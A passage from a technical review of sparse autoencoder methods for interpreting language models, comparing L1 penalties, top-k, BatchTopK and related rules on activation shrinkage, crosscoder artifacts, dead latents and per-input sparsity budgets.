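In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the refit closed only part of the reconstruction gap between L1 and top-k. It gave the best possible values for the latents that the encoder selected and the directions that the decoder learned, so the rest of the gap must come from the selection, the directions or both. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. Shrinkage might itself affect the selection, as in the example with three latents, because values that are too low leave an error that an extra latent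 can partly reduce. An SAE limited to a fixed average number of active latents then has fewer left for features that are present.

In the toy network, by contrast, the L1 selection seems to have been no worse for reconstruction than top-k's. Applying the percentages to the average errors that Bal reports for these settings would give an error of about 0.0013 for the L1 SAE and about 0.0037 for the top-k SAE, even though the L1 dictionary contained close matches for only 77% of the well-represented features, against 100% for top-k. But four free values can fit much of a vector in only eight dimensions, so Gao and colleagues' result is the better guide for language models.

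Another measure, used by Chaudhry and colleagues, is the average L1 norm of the reconstructions divided by that of the original activations, so 1 means no loss of magnitude. They find losses of up to about 25% under L1. Their top-k SAE, with 128 active latents on the small language model Pythia 70M, also scores below 1, at 0.954, although no penalty shrank its activations. It explained 90.4% of the variance, and a best-fit reconstruction that misses only the other 9.6% would have about $\sqrt{0.904} = 0.95$ of the original length, if the inputs average close to zero. The refit is a better test of shrinkage because this ratio also falls when activations are missing.

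### Remedies that keep a penalty

The simplest remedy is a weaker penalty. Gao and colleagues found that training with a small $\lambda$ and then applying top-k or a fixed threshold sometimes works better than training with a $\lambda$ large enough to reach the same sparsity. Most of the selection then happens at the cutoff, and the strong latents shrink less.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, try to correct the shrunken activations after training by fine-tuning a scaling factor for each latent. They start from an earlier finding that replacing one layer's activations in Pythia 70M with an SAE's reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. They attribute the reconstruction gap to shrinkage, which they call feature suppression.

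Multiplying a latent's activations by a constant factor only partly corrects the shrinkage, because the soft threshold subtracts the same amount, $\lambda$, from every active value. Suppose a latent has true values of 2 and 10 on two inputs and the penalty reduces them to 1 and 9. The best single factor is 1.12, which gives 1.12 and 10.1, so the strong activation is about right but the weak one is still 44% too low. Adding $\lambda$ back to every active value would restore both, and would turn the soft threshold into the hard threshold of a JumpReLU. When the latents' directions overlap, adding $\lambda$ is also inexact, because the amount of shrinkage depends on which other latents are active. Neither correction changes which latents the encoder selects.

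Gated SAEs address the problem during training. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced them in 2024, shortly before the JumpReLU version. The encoder computes two numbers for each latent, a gate $\pi_i$ and a magnitude $m_i$, and combines them as

$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[\pi_i > 0]\;\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i),$$

where the first factor is 1 if the gate is positive and 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gates. It can push a gate of 5 down to 4 without touching the magnitude, which training fits to the reconstruction error alone. Because the yes-or-no factor passes no gradient back to the gate, a second reconstruction term trains the gates to be informative about the input. The two paths share their weights up to a scale for each latent, so the design adds few parameters.

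Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gated SAEs reconstruct better at a given sparsity than the methods then in general use. In Gao and colleagues' comparison at 32,768 latents, Gated SAEs reconstructed about as well as top-k at equal L0. Refitting the values of an ordinary L1 SAE didn't bring its reconstruction to that level. If the two results are comparable, much of the damage from shrinkage happens during training, when the directions and the selection of active latents adapt to values that are too small. An L1 penalty on the gates alone apparently does much less harm.

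The adaptive lasso, an older idea from statistics, first estimates each unit's value, then gives units with larger estimates a smaller penalty weight. If $\lambda = 1$, the directions are perpendicular and each weight is one over the true value, components of 5, 3 and 1.2 become 4.8, 2.67 and 0.37. The bias now shrinks as the value grows, and the cutoff remains at 1.

Computing a preliminary estimate for every input would take too long in an SAE, so Chaudhry and colleagues keep a running average of each latent's activation over all inputs and use it to set one weight per latent. This average mixes how strong a latent is with how often it is active. A latent that reaches 10 on one token in 100,000 averages 0.0001, while one that reaches 0.1 on every hundredth token averages 0.001. The rare, strong latent would get the heavier penalty, which is the opposite of what the original method is meant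 to do. A latent with a low average early in training also gets a heavier penalty, which lowers its average further. On artificial data with strongly overlapping directions and 16 truly active units, most settings of their adaptive lasso collapsed to fewer than two active latents. They add a penalty on the squared values for stability, but this brings back some shrinkage.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive to one model

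If an L1 penalty lowers every active value by the same amount, the order of the values and the differences between them stay the same, but their ratios change, as when 5 and 3 become 4 and 2. Bal warns against using L1 activations to rank latents by strength or to set alarm thresholds. The ranking is unreliable mainly when the latents' directions overlap and their activations shrink by different amounts.

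Shrinkage does much more damage when an analyst treats a zero as evidence that a concept is absent. This happens with crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but describe two models at once. One encoder takes the activations of both a base model and a version trained further for chat. Each latent has a single activation value, $f_j$, and two decoder directions, one for each model. If the base direction has a length near zero, an analyst may wrongly conclude that chat training introduced the concept.

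Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show why that reading can fail. The L1 crosscoder adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\,\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big),$$

which charges for the latent's contribution to each model separately. The soft threshold then applies to each contribution. If a concept contributes 2 to the chat activations and 0.9 to the base activations, and $\lambda$ is 1, the fitted contributions are 1 and 0. The concept is present in both models, but the base direction has disappeared. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

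The same penalty permits a second error, called latent decoupling. One latent with a direction of length one in both models incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ at an activation of 1. Splitting it into two latents, one with only the base direction and one with only the chat direction, gives the same total penalty. When a concept appears in partly different contexts in the two models, the split version can describe it with fewer latents in the dictionary at no extra penalty. A budget on the number of active latents discourages the split version because that version uses two active latents where one would do.

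To test both explanations, they trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active on average, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat. They labelled a latent chat-only if its base direction was at most about a fifth as long as its chat direction. They then checked the labels with Latent Scaling, which uses the latent's activation values and chat direction to find the multiple that best fits the base activations, and divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the table, a chat-only label counts as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

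| Models compared | L1: labelled exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

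Two thirds of the concepts that the L1 crosscoder labeled as new in Gemma were not new. For the medical and reasoning models, nearly every such label was false. The Gemma crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent that pointed in almost the same direction, which is a direct sign of decoupling. Minder and colleagues found no comparable duplicates of chat-only latents under BatchTopK.

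The zeros in the last two BatchTopK rows are less impressive than they look, because a method can also avoid false labels by labeling nothing. On Gemma, 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the most chat-heavy directions passed a strict test, with ratios below 0.2 for both kinds of error, compared with just 13 of the 3,176 L1 latents. BatchTopK was much better at finding chat-only concepts, but only 134 of its latents met the cutoff for a chat-only label, so the labels missed more than half of those that passed. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the sparsity rule, because the two Gemma crosscoders also began training with different decoder lengths, 0.05 for L1 and 1.0 for BatchTopK.

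A causal test suggests that the L1 crosscoder learned much the same information as the BatchTopK crosscoder but organised it badly. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with those of the chat model. Adding all the latents removed 78% of the difference near the start of a response and 59% over full responses for both crosscoders. They then split the 3,176 most chat-heavy latents into halves by relative decoder length. For BatchTopK, the more chat-heavy half removed 50% of the early difference and the other half 6%. For L1, the more chat-heavy half did no better than the other, and sometimes worse. When the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, they performed almost as well as BatchTopK's. Someone who already has an L1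 crosscoder can therefore make much of it usable by re-ranking its latents this way, without training a new one.

### What a hard selection leaves out

A hard threshold leaves large values unchanged, but it is still biased. With a cutoff of 1, it sets a real activation of 0.9 to zero, just as a soft threshold does. It can also make the values it keeps too high near the cutoff. Suppose the true value is always 1 and the encoder's readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Half of the readings fall below the cutoff and become zero. The other half average 1.16, because only readings above the true value are kept. Averaged over all inputs, the latent's value appears to be 0.58.

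The refitting experiments adjust only the latents that are already active, so they can't detect a real but weak activation that top-k has set to zero. The finding that top-k values show no average bias therefore applies only to the activations that top-k keeps.

A per-input budget keeps or drops a latent depending on how strong the others are, so the bias it adds varies with context. A feature with the value 1 could average 1 in texts where the other latents are weak and 0 in texts where they are strong. With perpendicular directions, an L1 penalty of 0.5 would shrink it to 0.5 in both. This constant bias can be less of a problem when comparing one latent across very different inputs.

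Whether the loss of weak activations matters depends on how many of them are real. Gao and colleagues generated simple descriptions of latents from short token patterns. At similar L0, the descriptions covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations in top-k SAEs as in L1 SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that top-k produces fewer spurious activations. The result could also mean that some of the activations top-k removes follow patterns too subtle for short strings of tokens to express.

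In crosscoders, a BatchTopK budget favors shared latents. It ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models, so a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each can displace an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When Minder and colleagues chose the latents for each model separately, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed their tests did not increase. Favoring shared latents therefore seems to help somewhat here.

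Other errors that look like shrinkage remain without an L1 penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2025) shows that a latent for a general feature can fail to activate when a more specific latent activates in its place, and attributes this to optimising for sparsity. For example, a "mathematics" latent might not activate on algebra because the algebra latent already includes the mathematics direction. One active latent then represents both features, which helps under a fixed budget as well as under a penalty. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) finds that, in artificial examples where the strengths of co-occurring features vary, the general latent sometimes activates weakly instead of not at all. A low activation can therefore come from absorption rather than from the soft threshold.

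*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a distortion that comes from minimising reconstruction error when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated. Suppose one feature has a latent, a second has none, and the second is present on half of the inputs that contain the first. The direction that minimises the squared error on those inputs is the first feature's direction plus half of the second's. The latent then adds some of the second feature when that feature is absent, and too little of it when it is present. A top-k SAE minimises the same error, so replacing the L1 penalty with a budget does not remove this distortion.

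## Why do units go dead, and which method loses more of them?

A dead latent is one that has stopped activating on any input over a long stretch of data. It takes up memory and computing time but adds nothing to the reconstruction. Researchers differ on how long a latent must be inactive to count as dead. Anthropic's January 2024 notes use 2 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues use 10 million. Chaudhry and colleagues use 10,000 training steps, or about 41 million tokens in their largest experiment. The choice affects whether latents for rare properties are counted as dead. A latent that activates on average once in 5 million tokens has a 67% chance of not activating in 2 million tokens, but only a 14% chance of not activating in 10 million. Death rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

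### Two ways to lose the gradient

Under an L1 penalty, a latent dies when its pre-activation falls below zero on every input. The ReLU then has a slope of zero, so neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty changes the latent's weights.

New latents are especially at risk. Suppose a latent has value $z$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length one, and $e$ is the error that remains without it. The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $z - d\cdot e + \lambda$, so gradient descent lowers the value unless $d \cdot e$ is greater than $z + \lambda$. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with $e$ by only 0.036 times the length of $e$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the error has length 10, that overlap is 0.36, which is less than $\lambda$ alone. A latent whose encoder is unrelated to its decoder direction then moves towards zero on almost every input that activates it. In February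 2024, after studying a large cluster of latents that hardly ever activated, Anthropic similarly concluded that the L1 penalty was killing latents before they reached a useful direction.

Top-k has no penalty pushing latents down, but a latent still dies if it never ranks among the k largest, even if its pre-activation is always positive. With k = 32 and 32,768 latents, each latent would fire on one token in 1,024 if all were used equally, but usage is far from equal. Training strengthens the latents it selects, which makes them more likely to be selected again. Makhzani and Frey saw this on handwritten digits, and the same feedback can leave experts idle in mixture-of-experts layers. A smaller budget leaves more latents dead. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) describes top-k SAEs with 9,216 latents, trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. About 4% of the latents were dead at k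 = 256, 14% at k = 128 and 29% at k = 64.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many latents are already dead when training begins. They trace this to the average activation vector $\mu$. With the offsets at zero, the pre-activation of latent $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i\cdot(x - \mu),$$

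where $w_i$ holds its encoder weights. The first term is the same for every input. If $\mu$ is long compared with the variation around it, a latent whose weights point away from $\mu$ is negative on every input, and the few latents that point most closely along $\mu$ win every top-k selection.

They measure the problem by $\gamma$, the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For randomly chosen encoder weights and 100,000 test inputs, they derive

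$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $n$ is the number of latents in the dictionary, and $t_k$ is the cutoff that a fraction $k/n$ of normally distributed values exceed. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, if $\gamma$ is 5, then 20% of latents are below zero on every input and 94% are never in the top 64. If $\gamma$ is 15, the shares are 39% and 98%. Top-k therefore starts with many more dead latents than a plain ReLU on the same data.

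However, most of the extra deaths are easier to reverse. A dead latent gets no gradient of its own, so it can revive only if other parameters change. In artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, latents that were dead only because they weren't selected revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of the selected latents fell. Latents stuck below zero could not revive until the SAE's bias absorbed $\mu$, and after 2 million steps it had absorbed only about 90%. The falling activations also pushed some previously active latents below zero, which Simon and colleagues call collateral death.

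The fix is to subtract the offset before training, by setting the initial bias to the centre of the activations. In AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model, this cut the initial death rate from 98% to under 5%. The mean can be the wrong centre to use, however. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, a few tokens with extremely long vectors distorted the mean, and centring on it raised the initial death rate from 55% to 89%. Centring on the geometric median, which such outliers barely affect, reduced the rate to zero.

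For every language model they tested, Simon and colleagues could train a top-k SAE of 8,192 latents with none dead. Dead latents are harder to avoid in much larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues also start the bias at the geometric median, but without further remedies, up to 90% of their latents died.

### Reviving latents, or keeping them alive

The first widely used remedy was resampling, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied to SAEs on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. At intervals during training, resampling gives dead latents new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda instead restarted dead latents with ordinary fresh weights, and about 60% of his latents ended up activating on fewer than one token in 10,000. In an SAE from the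 original work, 4% of latents were dead and another 7% were that rare. Nanda suggests his simpler restart as a possible reason for the difference.

By January 2024, Anthropic was finding that more than half of the latents in very large SAEs could die despite resampling. Its next remedy, ghost gradients, gives dead latents a training signal at every step:

1. The SAE reconstructs the input as usual, which leaves an error vector.
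2. The dead latents alone make a second reconstruction, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential is always positive and has a positive slope even at negative pre-activations.
3. Training scales this second output to half the length of the error vector and computes the squared difference between the two.
4. It rescales this difference to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total.

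The second output is always too short, so the gradient tends to raise the dead latents' pre-activations. It also turns their decoder directions towards what the SAE is missing. The method often left no dead latents, but it roughly doubled the computation. In February, Anthropic reported a big improvement on one-layer models but little difference on larger ones. A bug had been applying ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. In its April notes, Anthropic reported that neither ghost gradients nor resampling improved the loss and that it had dropped both.

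A better initialization replaced them, in which the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent reads the same direction that it writes. A latent with direction $d$ then activates when the input has a positive component along $d$, and adding $d$ to the reconstruction tends to reduce the error from the first step. This makes the early downward push described above much weaker. Anthropic also increases the L1 coefficient gradually, which gives latents time to become useful before they incur the full penalty. At the end of training, under 1% of the latents were dead by the 10-million-sample definition.

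For top-k, Gao and colleagues combined this start with an auxiliary loss. Training flags latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens, takes the 512 of them with the largest pre-activations, and has them reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the active latents leave. If their output is $\hat{e}$, the total loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 .$$

The SAE has already computed the pre-activations, so the extra term adds only about 10% to the computation. In *Explanations that Transfer*, it reduced the number of dead latents at k = 64 from 2,713 to 38 on average over three runs, although the runs differed widely. At k = 128, the number fell from 1,296 to 184.

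The auxiliary loss works less well when the budget is very tight. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that SAEs with a lower k needed much more data to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still found dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs with 15 active latents on average. Many of these latents activated occasionally, but far too rarely to register within the window used to decide whether a latent is dead.

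Simon and colleagues explain another limit of the auxiliary loss. It applies a ReLU to the dead latents too, so those with negative pre-activations get no gradient from it. It helps mainly by keeping the pre-activations of unselected latents from falling below zero. On a layer of the protein model ESM3, the auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, while centring kept that share near zero.

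Anthropic's pre-activation loss, from January 2025, can reach the latents that are stuck below zero. Written with the pre-activation $\pi_i$, as its name implies, it adds

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - \pi_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

to the loss of a JumpReLU SAE, where $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold. Each latent below its threshold gets a constant push upwards, however far below it is. The coefficient is tiny, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, because almost every latent is inactive on almost every token and the pushes add up. Unlike the auxiliary loss, this term contains no information about the reconstruction error, so it can switch a latent on but can't tell it what to represent. Anthropic also sets the encoder offsets so that about 10,000 latents activate on each input at the start, and calls the term extremely helpful without giving figures for its effect.

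### Death rates with and without remedies

Before these remedies became common, large SAEs lost most of their latents under either method. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, a loss of 65%. Their own top-k SAE used the tied start and the auxiliary loss, and 7% of its 16 million latents, still more than a million, were dead.

Their smaller SAEs offer the fairest comparison, because both methods included measures against dead latents. On GPT-2 small, the L1 baselines, with four rounds of resampling, had about as many dead latents as the top-k SAEs, or fewer. This result and Anthropic's figure of under 1% give no reason to think that top-k keeps more latents alive.

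Without a remedy for dead units, which method loses more depends on how sparse the representation has to be. Top-k starts with more dead latents when the data are off-centre, but an L1 penalty can also kill latents that were active at the start. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on centred activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. No latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died under the strongest of four penalties. They add that lowering k during training can also kill latents in a top-k model, even though Makhzani and Frey had introduced such a schedule to keep units in use.

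### Correlated directions and the adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that latents die mainly because decoder directions overlap. Suppose two active latents have directions with a cosine of 0.99, and the input moves by 0.1 along the difference between them. To reconstruct the new input, one latent's value must rise by 0.71 and the other's fall by 0.71. If the directions were perpendicular, changes of 0.07 would be enough. A single-layer encoder needs very large weights to produce such large changes. Gradient descent tends to keep weights moderate. They argue that training therefore pushes the unstable latents below zero instead, and the ReLU keeps them there.

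The mathematics shows that the L1 solution is hard for such an encoder to learn. This difficulty plausibly causes dead latents, but that step is unproven. The argument doesn't apply directly to top-k. The simpler explanation proposed there is that correlated latents compete for the same places and the same few are repeatedly selected.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net, minimises

$$\tfrac12\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |z_i| + \lambda_2 \|z\|_2^2 .$$

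With the squared term, the best values change by at most $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the input. This limit is about 35 for the Llama 3.1 8B setting of $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$. In the example with two latents, the ratio is 10, and the squared term would lower it only to 9.8. The term can make a large difference only where active directions almost cancel out, which is more likely when dozens are active together.

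The weights $w_i$ work as in their adaptive lasso. A latent whose running average matches that of the most active 5% has a weight of 1, and in the Llama runs a latent at a hundredth of that level has the maximum weight of 10. The weights stay equal for the first 4,000 steps so that latents that are slow to activate don't get a heavier penalty from the start. The paper's discussion of Pythia attributes the lower death rate to a heavier penalty on frequently active latents, but its formula gives those latents a lighter penalty.

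The squared term is a more likely cause. The L1 penalty is the same whether one latent has the value 1 or two near-copies have 0.5 each, but the sum of squares is half as large in the second case, so even a small $\lambda_2$ favours keeping both active. The elastic net also uses an ordinary ReLU, so a latent cannot go dead because it was not selected.

They compared the method with top-k on artificial data and on two language models, Pythia and Llama. The artificial data combined 16 of 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. In the rows below, all of these directions shared a large common component. The Pythia SAEs had 4,096 latents and the Llama SAEs had 131,072. L0 is the intended number of active latents, though the elastic net's actual count was usually slightly higher.

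| Activations | L0 | Dead, top-k | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, top-k | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, strong overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Artificial, strong overlap | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
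| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On Llama, top-k lost far more latents than the penalty method at every sparsity level. On Pythia, top-k lost fewer at 16 active latents but more at 32. It's odd that more latents died with the larger budget on Pythia, since the opposite happened on the Gemini embeddings.

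The top-k SAEs in this comparison lacked their usual protections against dead latents. Chaudhry and colleagues gave no method an auxiliary loss or resampling, both to equalise compute and to see whether the elastic net could do without them. They also started the bias at zero, and they don't report starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose. The experiment therefore shows that the elastic net keeps more latents alive than untreated top-k in most settings, but not that it beats top-k as people normally train it, with an auxiliary loss that takes about 10% more compute.

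Another problem with the artificial data is that the inputs have a large average vector, because all the activations are positive and all the directions share a component. The published settings give a $\gamma$ of about 9. For that value, the formulas of Simon and colleagues predict that, before any training, 95% of latents never make the top 16 and 32% never rise above zero. The reported death rates after training are 98% for top-k and 41% for the elastic net. Much of the gap between the methods could therefore come from not centring the inputs rather than from the correlation between directions itself. When the directions share no component, $\gamma$ is close to zero, and all the methods worked reasonably well.

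### Wasted latents or too large a dictionary?

A latent may be dead because training failed, or because the dictionary has more latents than the data can use. One way to tell is to revive the dead latents and see whether they contribute anything.

In ESM3, dead latents kept a standard top-k SAE from learning features that it could have learned. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that matched them well. The standard SAE, with 8,192 latents, matched 73. With centring, an SAE of the same size matched 127, and one with only 2,048 latents matched 100. Gao and colleagues found that dead latents also made reconstruction substantially worse.

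On Llama, with about 32 active latents, the elastic net kept 58,000 latents alive and the top-k SAE roughly 16,000, but top-k's reconstructions explained two and a half times as much variance. The elastic net's extra latents may still represent rare properties that hardly affect the average error, and Chaudhry and colleagues note that a small working dictionary could miss rare but important features. But they didn't test whether people can interpret the latents.

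The paper also reports how closely each latent's direction resembles its nearest neighbour's, since near-copies would inflate the number of living latents. At 32 active latents on Pythia, the 90th percentile of this similarity was 0.63 for the elastic net and 0.33 for top-k. On Llama, it was 0.14 for the elastic net and 0.31 for top-k. The paper marks higher values as better for Pythia and lower values as better for Llama. At least on Pythia, some of the latents the elastic net keeps alive may be near-duplicates.

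Latents that rarely activate can be nearly useless. In Nanda's replication, the 60% of latents that activated very rarely were not interpretable, and removing them reduced the recovered share of the language model's performance by only one percentage point, from 92% to 91%. Their encoder directions were also nearly identical. Latents that represent rare properties of text should point in many different directions, so these look like latents that never learned anything. The large number of such latents and the small loss from removing them don't show that the dictionary was too large, because the same latents might have learned something useful with better training.

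Some latents count as dead only because they represent something rare. A latent for a property that occurs once in 100 million tokens will usually count as dead under a 10-million-token rule, even if it works perfectly. For Llama, Chaudhry and colleagues trained on about 400 million tokens of text, which would contain around four examples of such a property. They suggest that short training may explain part of the 39% to 55% of latents that stayed dead under their method. If so, the dictionary is too large for the amount of training data, though perhaps not for the model.

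## Should every input get the same number of active units?

A top-k SAE with k = 64 describes every token with 64 latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term in a dense legal argument. The objection is that some tokens have more to describe than others. A fixed budget adds weak, meaningless latents on simple inputs and cuts off latents that represent real content on complex ones. Gao and colleagues concede that using exactly k latents per token is probably not optimal and would rather limit the average.

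The clearest case of padding comes from tokens with massive activations, often the first token of a text. Their activation vectors are far longer than those of other tokens, and a single direction dominates them, so one latent along that direction would describe most of the vector. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs with k = 64 on GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On these tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction (absolute cosine of at least 0.1). Top-k training doesn't favor one latent over many here, because it doesn't penalize extra latents within the budget of k. For example, two latents tilted by the same angle to either side of the direction can add up to it exactly, because their sideways parts cancel.

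Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before the SAE and added it back afterwards. The error on the rest of the activation fell in all their models, by 0.8% to 34%. In GPT-2, about 84% of the improvement came from ordinary tokens, so wasted latents on the extreme tokens can't be the whole explanation.

### Changing k after training

One could train an SAE once and choose k for each input later. Gao and colleagues tested whether a trained top-k SAE still works when k is changed. It works with a smaller k, because the strongest latents alone give a reasonable reconstruction. The error keeps falling when k is slightly larger than in training, but it becomes much worse when k is larger still, although the language model's predictions degrade less. Gao and colleagues describe this as overfitting to k. A plausible cause is that training never fits a latent's value on inputs where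 the latent isn't selected.

Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the reconstruction errors for two budgets:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac18\,\mathcal{L}(4k).$$

With k = 32, each training step reconstructs the input once from the 32 strongest latents and once from the 128 strongest. This stopped the deterioration at larger budgets but slightly raised the error at k.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also replaced the top-k rule after training with one fixed threshold, so that the number of active latents could vary between tokens. For the Multi-TopK SAE, the two rules gave nearly the same error at the same average count. This is evidence against the objection that a fixed count leaves many tokens short of latents while giving others too many, since moving latents from the second group to the first should have lowered the error. Any sizeable gain would have to come from training with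 a variable count.

### A budget for the whole batch

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, does this with a small change to top-k:

1. The encoder computes the values of all latents for all n tokens in a batch.
2. The rule pools these values, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. One token may keep three latents and another a hundred.
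3. The decoder reconstructs each token from its remaining latents. Training minimises the squared error, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.
4. The smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches, gives a threshold θ.
5. After training, θ replaces the selection by batch, and a latent is active whenever its value exceeds θ.

The last step stops the latents active on a token from depending on which other tokens are in its batch. It also makes the SAE a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, whereas ordinary JumpReLU training learns a separate threshold for each latent.

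The three small inputs from the first section had components (5, 3, 0.8, 0.2), (1.2, 1.1, 1.05, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0). With k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the six largest components in the batch, which are 5, 3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.05 and 0.9. The inputs get two, four and zero active latents, and the total halved squared error is 0.40, compared with 1.30 under a budget of two each. If the directions are perpendicular, no other way of dividing six active latents among the inputs gives a lower total. An L0 penalty with any λ between 0.32 and 0.405 would select the same latents, so BatchTopK in effect applies one penalty to all inputs and sets its size automatically.

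On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than plain top-k at average counts of 16, 32 and 64. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, repeated the comparison on three layers of GPT-2 with 12,288 latents. Their errors imply these reductions from switching to BatchTopK:

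| Average active latents | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 64 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 128 | 5.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| 256 | 10.3% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

BatchTopK consistently improves average reconstruction over a plain top-k SAE, but only slightly at the counts people usually choose. On layer 8, interpolation suggests that a plain top-k SAE with about 34 active latents could reconstruct as well as BatchTopK does with 32. The fixed count could matter more to someone reading the list of active latents on a single token, where two or three spurious entries may mislead.

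The number of active latents varies widely between inputs under BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues saw counts from one to more than 80, with a peak at the low end that came from the marker at the beginning of each text. They take this as confirmation that a fixed k is too restrictive.

A fixed threshold also doesn't exactly control the average number of active units. *SoftSAE* reports results for BatchTopK SAEs trained on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. With k set to 100, the SAE averaged 108 active latents at test time, possibly because the test images came from a different collection than the training images.

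### A quota for each latent

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats all these rules as ways of filling in a table. Each row is a token, each column is a latent, and the total budget is the number of cells that may be active. Top-k allows k active cells in every row. Mutual Choice, which is essentially BatchTopK and appeared at about the same time, takes the largest values anywhere in the table. Feature Choice limits each column instead, so each latent activates on the tokens where its value is highest, up to a quota, and the number of active latents per token can vary. Some mixture-of-experts routers likewise choose tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token.

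The quotas can't all be equal, because some properties of text are far more common than others. In existing SAEs, Ayonrinde found that the frequency of the i-th most common latent is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{i + 6.8},$$

which makes the most common latent about 130 times as frequent as the thousandth. Quotas that followed this curve beat equal ones by more than 10% in the recovered performance of the language model. Training begins with Mutual Choice and can finish with a round of Feature Choice. An extra loss in the first phase supports latents that activate much less often than the curve predicts, before they die.

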